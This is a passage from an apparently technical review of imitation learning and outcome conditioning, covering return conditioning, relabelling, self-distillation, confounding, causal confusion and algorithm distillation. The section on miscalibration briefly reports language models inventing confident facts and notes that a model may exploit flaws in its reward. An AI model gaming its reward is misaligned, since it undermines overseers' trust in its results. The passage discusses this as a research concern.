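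Coverage can fail even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task that begins with a choice between two branches. The better branch gives a reward of 1 each time the demonstrator repeats an action it chooses there 10% of the time. The worse branch gives 0.5 each time the demonstrator repeats an action it chooses half the time. A return of 3 takes three rare choices on the better branch, which happen in a row once in 1,000 attempts, or six common ones on the worse branch, which happen in a row once in 64. Most histories with a return of 3 therefore began with the worse choice. Imitation favours the better branch only when the requested return is above H/2, where H is the horizon. With a horizon of 20, fewer than one history in ten billion has a return that high.

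Dynamic programming, the traditional alternative, avoids this difficulty. It calculates an action's value from the immediate reward and the value of the next state, so it needs examples of the individual steps but not of a whole successful history. It can also combine the good parts of different histories. For example, if one courier is quick only before reaching the depot and another only afterwards, dynamic programming can join the two quick halves. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that outcome conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data.

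*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that, with unlimited data, a policy can reliably deliver a requested outcome if and only if learning that the outcome occurred would not change the probabilities of the environment's responses. A return of 10 fails this test because the gamble always wins in histories with that return but wins only 10% of the time in reality. The method is therefore better suited to writing a proof than to holding a conversation, where the other person's replies are partly unpredictable.

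Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups histories so that a history's group depends as little as possible on chance events in the environment. It replaces each history's return with its group's average and conditions the policy on that average during training. In the example, grouping by action gives the safe histories an average of 2 and all the gambles an average of 1, so requesting the highest average selects the safe action. Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a gambling task, Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and the puzzle game 2048. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average return for each task, ESPER scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81, while ordinary conditioning on returns scored −0.02, 0.8 and 0.57.

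### How relabelling can make a policy worse

A history that misses its intended goal still shows how to reach wherever it ended up. Some methods therefore label each history with the outcome it achieved and train the policy as if that had been the aim. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that the resulting policy for an outcome e is

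π(a | s, e) ∝ β(a | s) × Q(s, a, e)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and Q(s, a, e) is the expected future reward for taking action a and then following β, if the reward is for achieving e. This is Bayes' rule again. The probability that e follows an action, with sooner outcomes counting for more, is itself an expected reward. Training therefore shifts probability towards actions with higher Q-values, and the new policy does at least as well as β on every task.

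However, β is the average behaviour across all the tasks in the record. An agent that had a separate policy for each task loses that specialisation when relabelling merges the data. Suppose a courier has one customer in the north and another in the south. The left road leads to the north customer 60% of the time and to the south customer 40% of the time, while the right road does the reverse. The courier's current policies choose the better road 90% of the time, so they reach the intended customer 58% of the time.

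If the courier serves both customers equally often, the merged record contains equal numbers of left and right turns. For the north customer, the new policy weights left by 0.5 × 0.6 and right by 0.5 × 0.4, so it goes left only 60% of the time and its success rate falls to 52%. Another round merges the data in the same way and produces the same policy. In Eysenbach and colleagues' counterexample, which has two tasks and a continuous range of actions, one round of training reduces the reward by about 13%. They also prove that repeated rounds can make a policy steadily worse.

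Their correction divides out the average behaviour. The learner clones the merged record without any outcome labels, which gives a policy π_N, and then calculates

new policy(a | s, e) ∝ β(a | s, e) × π(a | s, e)/π_N(a | s)

where β(a | s, e) is the previous policy for that task. For the north customer, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the left road and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the right. The probability of going left rises from 90% to about 93%, and further rounds bring it ever closer to 100%.

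With more than one step, the later actions in a relabelled history may have come from a policy for a different task. The convergence proof therefore requires the learner to discard such a history unless both tasks' policies give its actions nearly the same probability. If the ratio of those probabilities may differ from 1 by up to ε, the final policy's value is within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the best value. At γ = 0.9 this is 180ε, so ε must be tiny for the bound to be useful. The experiments omitted this restriction, so they tested a simpler algorithm than the one in the theorem.

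The correction improved the median result by only 3% on an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, but by 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues made the actions in the data uneven and by 62% when they made the goals uneven. Averaging also does little harm if different tasks take the agent to different states.

Imitating only the successful histories can maximise reward if the agent aims at the same outcome whenever it collects data. Eysenbach and colleagues turn an ordinary reward into such an outcome by randomly labelling results as successes, with a probability proportional to their reward. In the first example, the safe choice would count as a success 20% of the time and the gamble 10% of the time (whenever it wins). A policy conditioned on success would choose the safe action two thirds of the time, exactly as weighting by reward does. With exact updates and new data each round, the policy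 approaches the optimal one. Outcome conditioning failed in that example because it asked for a return of 10 instead of success defined in this way.

### A lower bound on the reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning (and can be improved)*, argue that cloning selected histories maximises a lower bound on expected reward. The argument rests on the inequality x ≥ 1 + ln x. If μ is the policy that produced the data and rewards are never negative, then

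J(π) = E_μ[R(z) × π(z)/μ(z)] ≥ E_μ[R(z) × (1 + ln(π(z)/μ(z)))]

where E_μ is the average over histories from μ. The only part of the right-hand side that depends on π is the average of R(z) ln π(z), which is the objective for weighting by reward. If R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, maximising the bound means cloning the successes.

The bound equals the true value when π equals μ, so a policy that raises the bound must earn at least as much as the policy that produced the data. But the policy that maximises the bound may not maximise the reward. In the gamble example, choosing the safe action two thirds of the time gives a bound of 1.58 and a true value of 1.67. Always choosing it gives a true value of 2, but the bound is minus infinity because the policy gives zero probability to the winning gambles in the data. The bound penalises moving far from the data even when the move is an improvement,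 so the learner needs new data to keep improving.

For a language model answering a question with a fixed checker, one round of imitation could in principle be enough to maximise reward. Text generation has no outside randomness, so a perfect copy of the correct answers to a question would always be correct. In practice the copy is imperfect, must also answer new questions, and learns nothing from questions it has never answered correctly. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that leaving out failures also keeps the policy close to its data, which limits progress between rounds of data collection. According to *Agent Q*, cloning filtered text tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning.

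Some developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes this approach for agents that operate computers. Each round fine-tunes the same starting model on all the verified histories collected so far. The developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the agents beyond the level where fine-tuning plateaus.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

Self-distillation creates better examples instead of selecting them. A language model attempts a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution. A copy of the model sees this feedback and acts as the teacher. The original model learns to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the feedback. Since the teacher usually earns more reward, one might expect every small step towards it to increase the model's reward.

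Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that imitating only the successful histories need not maximise reward. In their counterexample, a student model chooses between three answers and learns by reducing the KL divergence from student to teacher (the reverse KL). The last two columns of the table below show the student after a step of size 0.1, ignoring higher-order terms.

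| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step | After a cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 30% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 38.6% | 41.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 50% | 65% | 55.2% | 51.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.280 |

The student gives the mediocre answer nine times as much probability as the teacher does, so the reverse-KL step mainly lowers that answer's probability. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad answer, which starts ten times as likely as the excellent one. A student that kept training towards this fixed teacher could still eventually match it and earn 0.325. The setback matters more in self-distillation if the teacher is updated along with the student, because the target may then move before the student reaches it.

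Agrawal and colleagues propose using cross-entropy instead, which is the log-loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of recorded actions. A small step then moves the student directly towards the teacher and raises the student's reward in proportion to the teacher's advantage. The proof holds the distribution of states fixed and assumes the student's network can represent the move.

They also criticise methods that compare student and teacher one word at a time and ignore how an early word affects later disagreement. In a two-step example, such a method's reward stays at 1/3, while a method that accounts for later disagreement reaches 2/5. But the second method gains only because it learns to avoid a branch where it can't match the teacher, and the reward happens to be elsewhere. If the reward were on that branch, the same change would lower the method's reward from 1/3 to 1/5.

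Their algorithm, DistIL, combines both changes. On science questions, with the model's own correct answers as feedback, the language model Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% after five hours of training with DistIL, compared with 73.0% with a reverse-KL method and 71.1% with the better of two versions of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In another experiment, the models trained on 738 mathematics problems that they almost never solved. GRPO left their scores unchanged, and cloning the correct solutions lowered most of them. DistIL, which gave the teacher the solutions, did best on most of the tests. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new objective and how much from accounting for later disagreement.

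### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can use a record of its own behaviour to predict what it will do next, and then choose something better. The theory of such agents starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every environment in a very broad class, weights each by how well it explains the history, and plans the best response. AIXI requires unlimited computation. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the planning with a model of its own behaviour. As Kim and Lee (2026) explain in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, it simulates how it would act after each available action, estimates the resulting value Q(h, a) from the history h, and chooses

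a\* = the action with the highest Q(h, a)

This choice is the maximising step. The self-model only imitates the agent's past behaviour, so an agent that sampled its actions from it would keep acting as it did before.

Suppose the right road gives a reward of 6, while the left road leads to a junction where one turn gives 10 and the other nothing. The agent has so far turned at random at the junction and expects to do so again, so it values the left road at 5 and goes right. But whenever it does reach the junction, it compares the two turns and takes the better one. Once the probability of that turn under its self-model exceeds 60%, the agent values the left road above 6 and goes left. Each time the agent chooses the best action, it gains evidence about how it will act later, which improves its decisions at earlier steps.

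The agent can learn this only if it sometimes goes left, so Kim and Lee make it choose a random action with a small probability τ. They also propose AIQI, an agent that needs no model of the environment. It predicts the distribution of its own returns after each action and chooses the action with the highest average. This reverses outcome conditioning, which predicts the action from the return. In the gamble example, AIQI would learn that gambling has a one in ten chance of returning 10, value it at 1, and choose the safe action.

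Kim and Lee prove that, for any ε above zero, AIQI's settings can be chosen so that its value eventually stays within ε of the best achievable, with probability 1. The theorem covers every environment in the class but doesn't limit how long this takes. The proof requires τ to be at most ε(1 − γ)/10, or 0.001 when ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. It also assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the predictor's hypotheses include the correct distribution of the agent's returns. This assumption is hard to satisfy because the returns depend on the agent's actions, which depend on the predictor. The known solution uses a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Kim and Lee extend their proof to Self-AIXI with random exploration, and say that the original proof for Self-AIXI relied on unjustified assumptions.

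When several agents interact, an agent's prediction of its own actions can also affect what it expects from others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions and observations together. Such an agent may cooperate with an identical copy because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Under a grain-of-truth assumption, these agents converge to behaviour that is nearly the best response to their own beliefs, including their beliefs about how similar they are to others. This guarantee differs from coming within ε of the best achievable value.

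AIQI's guarantee also requires the agent to learn from its own history. If the record comes from another agent, AIQI values each action as if that agent will make the later choices. Suppose the other agent always turns at random at the junction. AIQI would value the left road at 5 and go right for a reward of 6, even though it could go left and then take the turn with a reward of 10. Kim and Lee prove that in some environments this loss never disappears, even though another policy could learn to act optimally from the same record. AIXI can avoid the mistake because it learns how the environment responds and plans its own later actions.

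## What goes wrong when the demonstrator knows something the imitator does not?

A prize is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door. A host tells the demonstrator where it is, and the demonstrator opens that door. The record shows which door the demonstrator opened and what was behind it, but not the host's tip. Keeping only the successful histories doesn't help the imitator, because every history ends with the prize.

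A learner can infer from this record that demonstrators open each door half the time and that the prize is always behind the door they open. Both predictions are correct for demonstrators. But when the learner plays without the host, it picks a door at random, say the left one, and its model then predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the true probability is still ½. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same example, with boxes instead of doors and a frog in the losing box, and calls the error a self-delusion.

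The false certainty does harm when another decision depends on it. Suppose that before the door opens, the player may bet on finding the prize, winning 10 if it is there and losing 20 if it isn't. Demonstrators always bet. An imitator that does the same loses 5 on average, but it would earn 0 by not betting.

The guarantees for cloning don't apply here because they assume that the environment responds to the imitator's actions as it did to the demonstrator's. In the record, choosing the left door wins the prize every time, but the imitator wins only half the time by choosing it.

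### Observing an action and taking one

Let θ be the location of the prize and a the chosen door. After seeing a demonstrator open the left door, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = left | a = left) = P(a = left | θ = left) × P(θ = left)/P(a = left) = (1 × ½)/½ = 1

This is correct for a demonstrator, because the prize's location determined the choice. It is wrong for an imitator that chose at random. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the imitator's own actions as interventions, written do(a). An intervention sets the action from outside and cuts its link with whatever would normally cause it. The imitator's choice then provides no evidence about θ, although its result still does. After an action a and an observation o, the two calculations are

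treating the action as an observation: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

treating it as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Before the door opens, the second calculation correctly leaves the probability at ½, but the imitator can't tell from the record alone that this calculation is right. If the host waited for the player to choose and then put the prize behind that door, the record would look the same, but choosing the left door would guarantee a prize there. The correct calculation depends on whether the player's choice causes the prize's placement or the reverse.

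The difference is larger over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. If an imitator tries a machine and wins nothing, that result is three times as likely if the machine is not the best. But the demonstrator is six times as likely to pick a machine if it is the best, so an imitator that also counts its own choice as evidence doubles its odds that the machine is the best, despite the loss.

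In one 20-round run, such an imitator chose the same inferior machine 19 times and won five times. It settled on the best machine in one of three runs. An imitator that treated its actions as interventions ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation shows why the first method gets stuck.

The corrected imitator behaves as if it drew a guess about θ from its current beliefs and then did what the demonstrator would do if the guess were true. This strategy, called Thompson sampling, converges to the demonstrator's behaviour under broad conditions, but it doesn't necessarily maximise reward along the way. In the door game, the imitator would guess half the time that it had picked the wrong door and refuse to bet, as an informed demonstrator would. It would bet the other half of the time and average −2.5, which is still worse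 than never betting.

Ortega and colleagues train such an imitator by letting it act and then asking the demonstrator, who still knows θ, what to do next. The imitator learns to predict the answer, while its own action remains in its history. The procedure resembles DAgger, but here it is necessary even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. They regard learning from a fixed record as an open problem. Suppose the demonstrator in a recorded game opened the left-hand door and the imitator picks the right-hand one. The developer can't continue with another recording in which the demonstrator opened the right-hand door, because in that game the prize was on the right.

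### When hidden knowledge is harmless

Some of what a demonstrator knows doesn't matter to an imitator. Suppose a courier has two routes and takes the ferry whenever they are in the mood for it. An imitator that can't see the mood can still match the courier's average delivery time by copying how often the courier takes each route, because the mood doesn't affect how long either route takes.

Now suppose that each day one of the two routes, with equal probability, is jammed and takes 50 minutes, while the other is clear and takes 30. The courier hears on the radio which route to avoid and always takes 30 minutes. A clone without a radio uses each route half the time and averages 40 minutes. The jam is a hidden confounder, a variable missing from the record that influences both the action and its outcome.

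Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove that cloning earns the demonstrator's expected reward under two conditions. There must be no hidden confounders, and the imitator must see every recorded variable that directly influences the demonstrator's actions. They also give a more general condition, which lets the imitator base each action Xᵢ on a chosen set of recorded variables Zᵢ. For each action, at least one of the following must hold:

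- Once the imitator makes the later decisions, Xᵢ no longer affects the outcome.
- Once we know Zᵢ, nothing links Xᵢ to the outcome except the effects of Xᵢ itself.

The imitator then copies P(Xᵢ | Zᵢ), the demonstrator's action frequencies given those variables. Its expected reward equals the demonstrator's in every environment that fits the assumed causal diagram, regardless of how reward depends on the outcome. The courier's log fails the second requirement, because the jam links the choice of route to the delivery time. If the log included the radio reports, they could serve as Zᵢ and the clone would average 30 minutes.

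*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) proves that, for a single action that affects the reward, the second requirement is also necessary. Without a suitable set of variables, no method can guarantee the demonstrator's performance in every environment that fits the diagram. Imitation may still be possible in a particular case, because the probabilities in the record can supply information that the diagram lacks. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives complete conditions for cloning a series of actions. If they fail, cloning goes wrong in some environment that fits the diagram, though not necessarily the one at hand. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 10,000 random environments for each of several diagrams. Where the condition could be met, the usual ways of choosing inputs missed the demonstrator's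 performance by 0.05% to 0.27% on average, compared with 0.04% to 0.05% for inputs chosen by the theorem. The courier's ten-minute loss is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

Inferring a reward first doesn't avoid the problem. In the courier's log, every bridge trip and every ferry trip took 30 minutes, so a learner that estimates the results of a new policy from the log will predict 30 minutes for any policy. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point with an example in which a driver watches the tail lights of the car in front, but the imitator learns from drone footage that doesn't show them. The imitator earns half the driver's reward, yet the standard estimate for every policy is the driver's full reward.

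Newer methods try to use what the record reveals about the hidden variables. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates what only the expert can see from noise hidden from both expert and imitator, and uses earlier parts of the history to correct for the noise. It reports better results than existing causal methods on simulated control tasks. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) finds that earlier causal methods perform poorly on long tasks with many variables, and proposes two new algorithms for such tasks.

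### Mistaking an effect for a cause

An imitator can also fail when it sees everything the demonstrator used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. On the road, it doesn't brake until the light comes on, which happens only when it brakes. A network trained with the dashboard masked has to predict braking from pedestrians instead, and drives well.

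This error, known as causal confusion, differs from hidden confounding because the imitator has all the relevant information but relies on the wrong part of it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) draws the same distinction. It also describes experiments in which causal confusion affected rewards learned from human preferences, even when the learner had many comparisons.

The demonstrator's previous action is often the misleading clue. Suppose a driver switches between braking and not braking once every 20 steps on average. The rule "repeat the previous action" predicts the driver's actions with 95% accuracy, but a car that follows it never starts or stops braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

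De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, keeping the networks and demonstrations otherwise the same. The imitators with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or never did as well. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions of held-out demonstrations but lowered the score in play. The researchers also cite an earlier driving-simulator experiment, in which a network that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better but averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 without that information.

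Their remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset works. The developer can run the policies and compare their total rewards, or ask the demonstrator about situations where the policies disagree. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion subsets, so the method assumes that each input raises or lowers performance by a fixed amount. On the two control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to identify the true causes. Asking the demonstrator didn't work on the Atari games, where the developer had to use the reward. The method also needs inputs that separate one feature of the scene from another.

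Other remedies use information that is available without trial runs. *Fighting Copycat Agents* assumes that the previous action is the misleading clue and trains the imitator only on recorded data. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recorded gaze data to direct the imitator's attention to the places where human demonstrators looked.

### When the history reveals what was hidden

If roadworks block one of the courier's routes for a month, an imitator can learn which one from a single slow trip. Past trips wouldn't help it predict today's jams if the routes jammed at random each day. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study problems where a hidden context, such as the location of the roadworks, stays fixed for a whole episode. The demonstrator knows the context from the start, while the imitator has to infer it from the history so far.

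They measure the average difference in reward per step between demonstrator and imitator over a very long episode, so early mistakes don't count if the imitator eventually stops making them. Let u again be the most that one mistake can cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. For an imitator trained on its own histories with the demonstrator's advice,

long-run difference per step ≤ u × (the imitator's error late in the episode)

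This error approaches zero if the history eventually reveals enough about the context and the policy class can use that information. The imitator then matches the demonstrator, provided u is limited. Methods that let the imitator act but don't consult the demonstrator have a similar guarantee. For cloning from a fixed record, the corresponding bound adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones that an uninformed imitator can hardly avoid. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss is about as large as this bound, even when the clone's late errors on the demonstrator's own histories vanish.

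Ortega and colleagues describe a self-delusion in which a clone treats its first guess as if an informed demonstrator had made it, and then repeats it. Swamy and colleagues simulated the problem with five slot machines for 2,000 rounds under many settings. The on-policy imitator matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback contained any information. The offline imitator succeeded under some settings, but under others it stuck with its first choice and was right only a fifth of the time. Small changes in the settings could determine whether it succeeded.

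If the demonstrator picks the best machine 60% of the time, an imitator that is nearly sure of a wrong machine tends to become surer when more than about 14% of the feedback is misleading. If the demonstrator picks the best machine 90% of the time, this calculated threshold falls to about 3%. A more reliable demonstrator can therefore be harder to imitate, because the imitator treats its own choices as stronger evidence of which machine is best.

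Swamy and colleagues also trained two simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the demonstrator knew. One robot's imitator could observe whether it was running too fast or too slow, while the other's imitator learned the target after 200 steps. Giving a clone the last five steps of history made it perform worse on average. With the same history, an imitator trained with DAgger showed no sharp drop in performance and predicted the demonstrator's actions better. The experiment used only four training runs per method, but its cloning result agrees with the driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite.

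### Copying an expert that sees the full state

Robotics developers sometimes create this mismatch on purpose. In a simulator, they can give an expert policy the exact position and speed of every joint, which makes it much easier to train by reinforcement learning. They then train a second policy to copy the expert using only camera images. This is called privileged expert distillation. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares it with reinforcement learning directly from the images, which tends to be slower and less stable.

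Their analysis uses the probability that the imitator's best guess about the true state is wrong, given everything it has seen. If an episode's total reward is at most 1 and the imitator has learned the correct probabilities of the possible states, then

expert's value − imitator's value ≤ 2 × (the sum of these error probabilities over all steps)

With an error probability of 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the loss is at most 0.2. Raising the error probability to 0.01 raises the bound to 2, which is uninformative.

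Song and colleagues study when the errors stay small, using a model in which each image normally identifies the state, but with a small probability δ comes from some other distribution and may be misleading. If the state changes deterministically, the evidence from successive images adds up, because knowing the state at one step lets the imitator calculate the next. Distillation is then competitive with reinforcement learning. If the state changes randomly, every step adds new uncertainty, and a misleading image can leave the imitator unsure again. Some of this error remains however much data the imitator has. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' positive result, which concerns a context that never changes during an episode.

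Reinforcement learning instead requires that the last few images lead to about the same beliefs about the state as the full history would, even if those beliefs are uncertain. The policy can then learn whichever action works best under that uncertainty. In the door game, a policy trained by reinforcement learning would learn not to bet, while an imitator would only have examples from a demonstrator who was never uncertain.

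Song and colleagues tested these ideas on three simulated walking and running tasks: a two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. As they added random noise to the robots' movements, distillation became less competitive with reinforcement learning. The expert that performed the task best was not always the best one to copy. Experts trained with extra movement noise could produce better imitators, which also predicted the expert's actions more accurately. A likely reason is that these experts act more similarly in similar states, so an imitator that is slightly wrong about the state still chooses nearly the right action.

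Distillation can't teach an imitator to look for information that the demonstrator already has. If a player in the door game could pay 1 to look behind a door, an uninformed player who planned to bet should look first. The demonstrator never needs to look, so the imitator never sees anyone do it.

### Stating what only the writer knew

An online essay, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, applies this reasoning to language models. People who write about a subject often know things that a model doesn't, and therefore rarely ask questions or admit to being unsure. A model that copies them will ask just as rarely. If u is the missing information, o is what the model has, and π_E is the writers' policy, a perfect copy follows

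π(a | o) = ∑ P(u | o) × π_E(a | o, u), summed over the possible values of u

The imitator in effect guesses the hidden fact u and then writes as confidently as someone who knew it. Suppose biographers who know that a painter was born in 1871 simply state the year, while a model gives 1871 a 60% probability and 1874 a 40% probability. Even a perfect imitator with these probabilities writes "1874" 40% of the time, without any sign of doubt. Its probabilities may be accurate, but a reader sees only a confident statement of one year.

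The essay's main concern is that this failure is silent. If a developer forgets to include a necessary fact in the prompt, the model invents one instead of asking for it. When the model knows more than the writers, it can ask for information it doesn't need. Differences in ability can have the same effect as differences in information. For example, a model worse at mental arithmetic than the people it copies will use a calculator too rarely.

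Self-delusion can then compound the error. Once a model has written "1874", it predicts its next words partly from that answer. In the training text, such an answer came from someone who had a reason to write it, so the model can treat its own guess as evidence. Ortega and colleagues describe an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. They expect the effect to be small when the conversation contains plenty of information about what is true. They also warn that training new models on text that earlier models wrote will reinforce the earlier mistakes.

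According to the essay, reinforcement learning encourages better calibration because an overconfident agent earns less reward, but this depends on how the reward is set. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses 2 and "I don't know" earns 0, the model should answer only when it is more than two thirds sure, so it would decline to give the painter's birth year. According to the essay, a model may also exploit flaws in the reward, and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model discourages improvements in calibration as much as any other change. The essay suggests a penalty that would be small for those improvements.

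In the discussion of another online post, *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, one participant objects that passive learning can teach a lot about causes. People learn science from books without repeating the experiments, so a model might learn from text how a model like itself would behave in the world, and improve on that through reinforcement learning. Another participant agrees that imitating human discussions of causality takes some causal reasoning, but questions how robust that reasoning would be. A model that understands the problem could still write like an informed author, because the log-loss rewards predicting the author's text as accurately as possible.

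*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues more broadly that a model that can predict a capable expert usually doesn't make an equally capable agent. How much this explains about language models is still uncertain. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* reports no experiment and points to cases where GPT-2 and GPT-3 invented facts. Those models might also have done so for other reasons, such as copying writers who were wrong. A direct test would train two copies of one model on equally confident answers, one on facts the model already knew and the other on facts it didn't. If the argument is right, the second copy should invent more answers to new questions.

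## Can a learner's improvement be copied from the record of its learning?

The demonstrators in the door game knew the answer from the start, so nobody could learn from them how to find it. A beginner's record, such as the new courier's early trips, includes the learning itself. Those trips can help an observer infer the courier's reward, but a learner could also try to copy how the courier learned, so that the learner improves by itself on new tasks.

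Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, use the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for a model's ability to work out what a task requires from its interaction history and then act better, while its weights stay fixed. The model's context is the part of that history it can see.

### Cloning a learning history

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, applied behavioural cloning to learning histories. Their method, algorithm distillation, has four steps:

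1. The developer picks many related tasks, such as finding a goal that is hidden in a different place each time.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm, the source, starts from scratch on each task. The developer saves its observations, actions and rewards, from the first random moves to the final skill.
3. A sequence model, the student, learns to predict each action from what came before it in the same history.
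4. The developer freezes the student's weights and gives it a new task with an empty context, which the student fills with its own attempts.

The student was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It was trained to minimise the usual log-loss, summed over all tasks and steps. Its inputs included the rewards, but the objective included no term for increasing them.

Accurate prediction may still require a model of how the source learns. Suppose the source is UCB (short for upper confidence bound), a standard rule for choosing between slot machines. One version tries each machine once and then always picks the machine with the highest

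average payout so far + 1/√(number of tries)

The second term favours machines that UCB has tried less often. Suppose the left machine pays 1 on its first try and the right one pays 0. Left scores 1 + 1 = 2 and right scores 0 + 1 = 1, so UCB plays left. If left then pays nothing twice, its score falls to 1.21 and then to 0.91, and UCB switches to the right machine, which has never paid. A student that expects UCB to stay with the machine that has paid more will get this wrong. The student has to keep track of payouts and tries to predict the switch reliably, and that is most of what UCB does.

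Most reinforcement learning algorithms change more slowly, with the policy barely changing within an episode, so the context has to cover several episodes. A student that sees only a few steps can predict the next action by judging how skilled the source currently is, and when it acts for itself it will stay at that level. Over several episodes the source's improvement becomes visible, and the best prediction is play slightly better than the play in the context. When Laskin and colleagues varied the context length on a small grid task, the student needed a context of two to four episodes to learn nearly optimal behaviour, though the first signs of improvement appeared at about one episode.

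A student could make such predictions in two ways. It may have learned a rule that, like the source's, turns experience into better behaviour. Or it may have memorised the sequence of behaviours, from clumsy to expert, that the source went through on one task after another. It would then use the context only to find its current place in that sequence and move to the next behaviour. Either student would improve on a new but similar task, but only the first could keep improving beyond the end of the sequence.

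### Faster than the source, but not better

Laskin and colleagues first distilled UCB on a problem with ten slot machines and 100 plays. During training the rewards were on odd-numbered machines 95% of the time, and in the test they were on even-numbered machines 95% of the time. The student did nearly as well as UCB in the test, and it could not have done so by memorising which machines usually gave rewards in training. A second student, trained in the same way but only on expert histories, did poorly even on familiar tasks. These results are fairly good evidence that the first student had copied UCB's way of exploring.

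In the other tasks, the agent had to find things it couldn't see. One used an invisible key and then an invisible door on a nine-by-nine grid, which allows 6,561 combinations of positions. The student was trained on fewer than 2,000 of these and was nearly optimal on a test set of mostly new ones. In another experiment, Laskin and colleagues filled the context with histories from a partly trained source. The student trained on expert histories roughly maintained the level of play in those histories, while the distilled student improved on it until it was nearly optimal.

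On the navigation tasks, the students also needed much less experience than the source algorithms, which ran many copies of an agent in parallel (100 on the grid tasks) and pooled what the copies learned. Each copy therefore improved faster than it could have from its own experience alone, and a student that imitates one copy's record learns at that faster pace. Laskin and colleagues obtained a similar gain with a single-copy source by keeping only every tenth episode of its record.

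The extra speed must come from what the student's weights retain from other tasks, because its context doesn't contain the missing experience. Similarly, an apprentice who has watched a courier take weeks to find a short cut can use it on the first day without getting any better at finding short cuts.

In the end the source algorithm performed slightly better than the student, although it needed a separate network for every task. The procedure also trained each source until it reached the best policy, so the records contained expert play. The test tasks put the goals in new places but kept the same rooms and controls. These navigation results are what one would expect from a student that had acquired a learning rule, but also from one that only stepped through a sequence of increasingly good behaviours copied from the records.

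### Training on the best actions

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed the decision-pretrained transformer, a student that predicts the best action instead of the source's next action. Its input is the current state and a set of past interactions with a task, and its training label is the optimal action for that task.

Suppose one of two slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The left machine has been played once and paid out. Among training tasks with this history, the left machine is better 75% of the time, so the student learns to choose it with probability 0.75. This is Thompson sampling, which the corrected imitator in the door game also does. A student distilled from UCB would choose the right machine, because UCB tries every machine once before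 comparing them.

The labels come from an expert that never needs to explore, but the student explores because its context doesn't yet identify which expert to copy. The student also avoids the self-delusion of the imitator in the door game, provided that the actions in its context come from an algorithm without access to the answer, since those actions then give no clues to it. Ortega and colleagues' training method, in which the imitator acts and an informed demonstrator supplies the correct action, has the same structure.

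Lee and colleagues prove that their student can learn faster than the algorithms that generated its training histories. This is possible because the student is trained to predict better actions than those algorithms took. Training it this way requires knowing the best action for every training task, or at least estimating it from the complete history.

### What the theory guarantees

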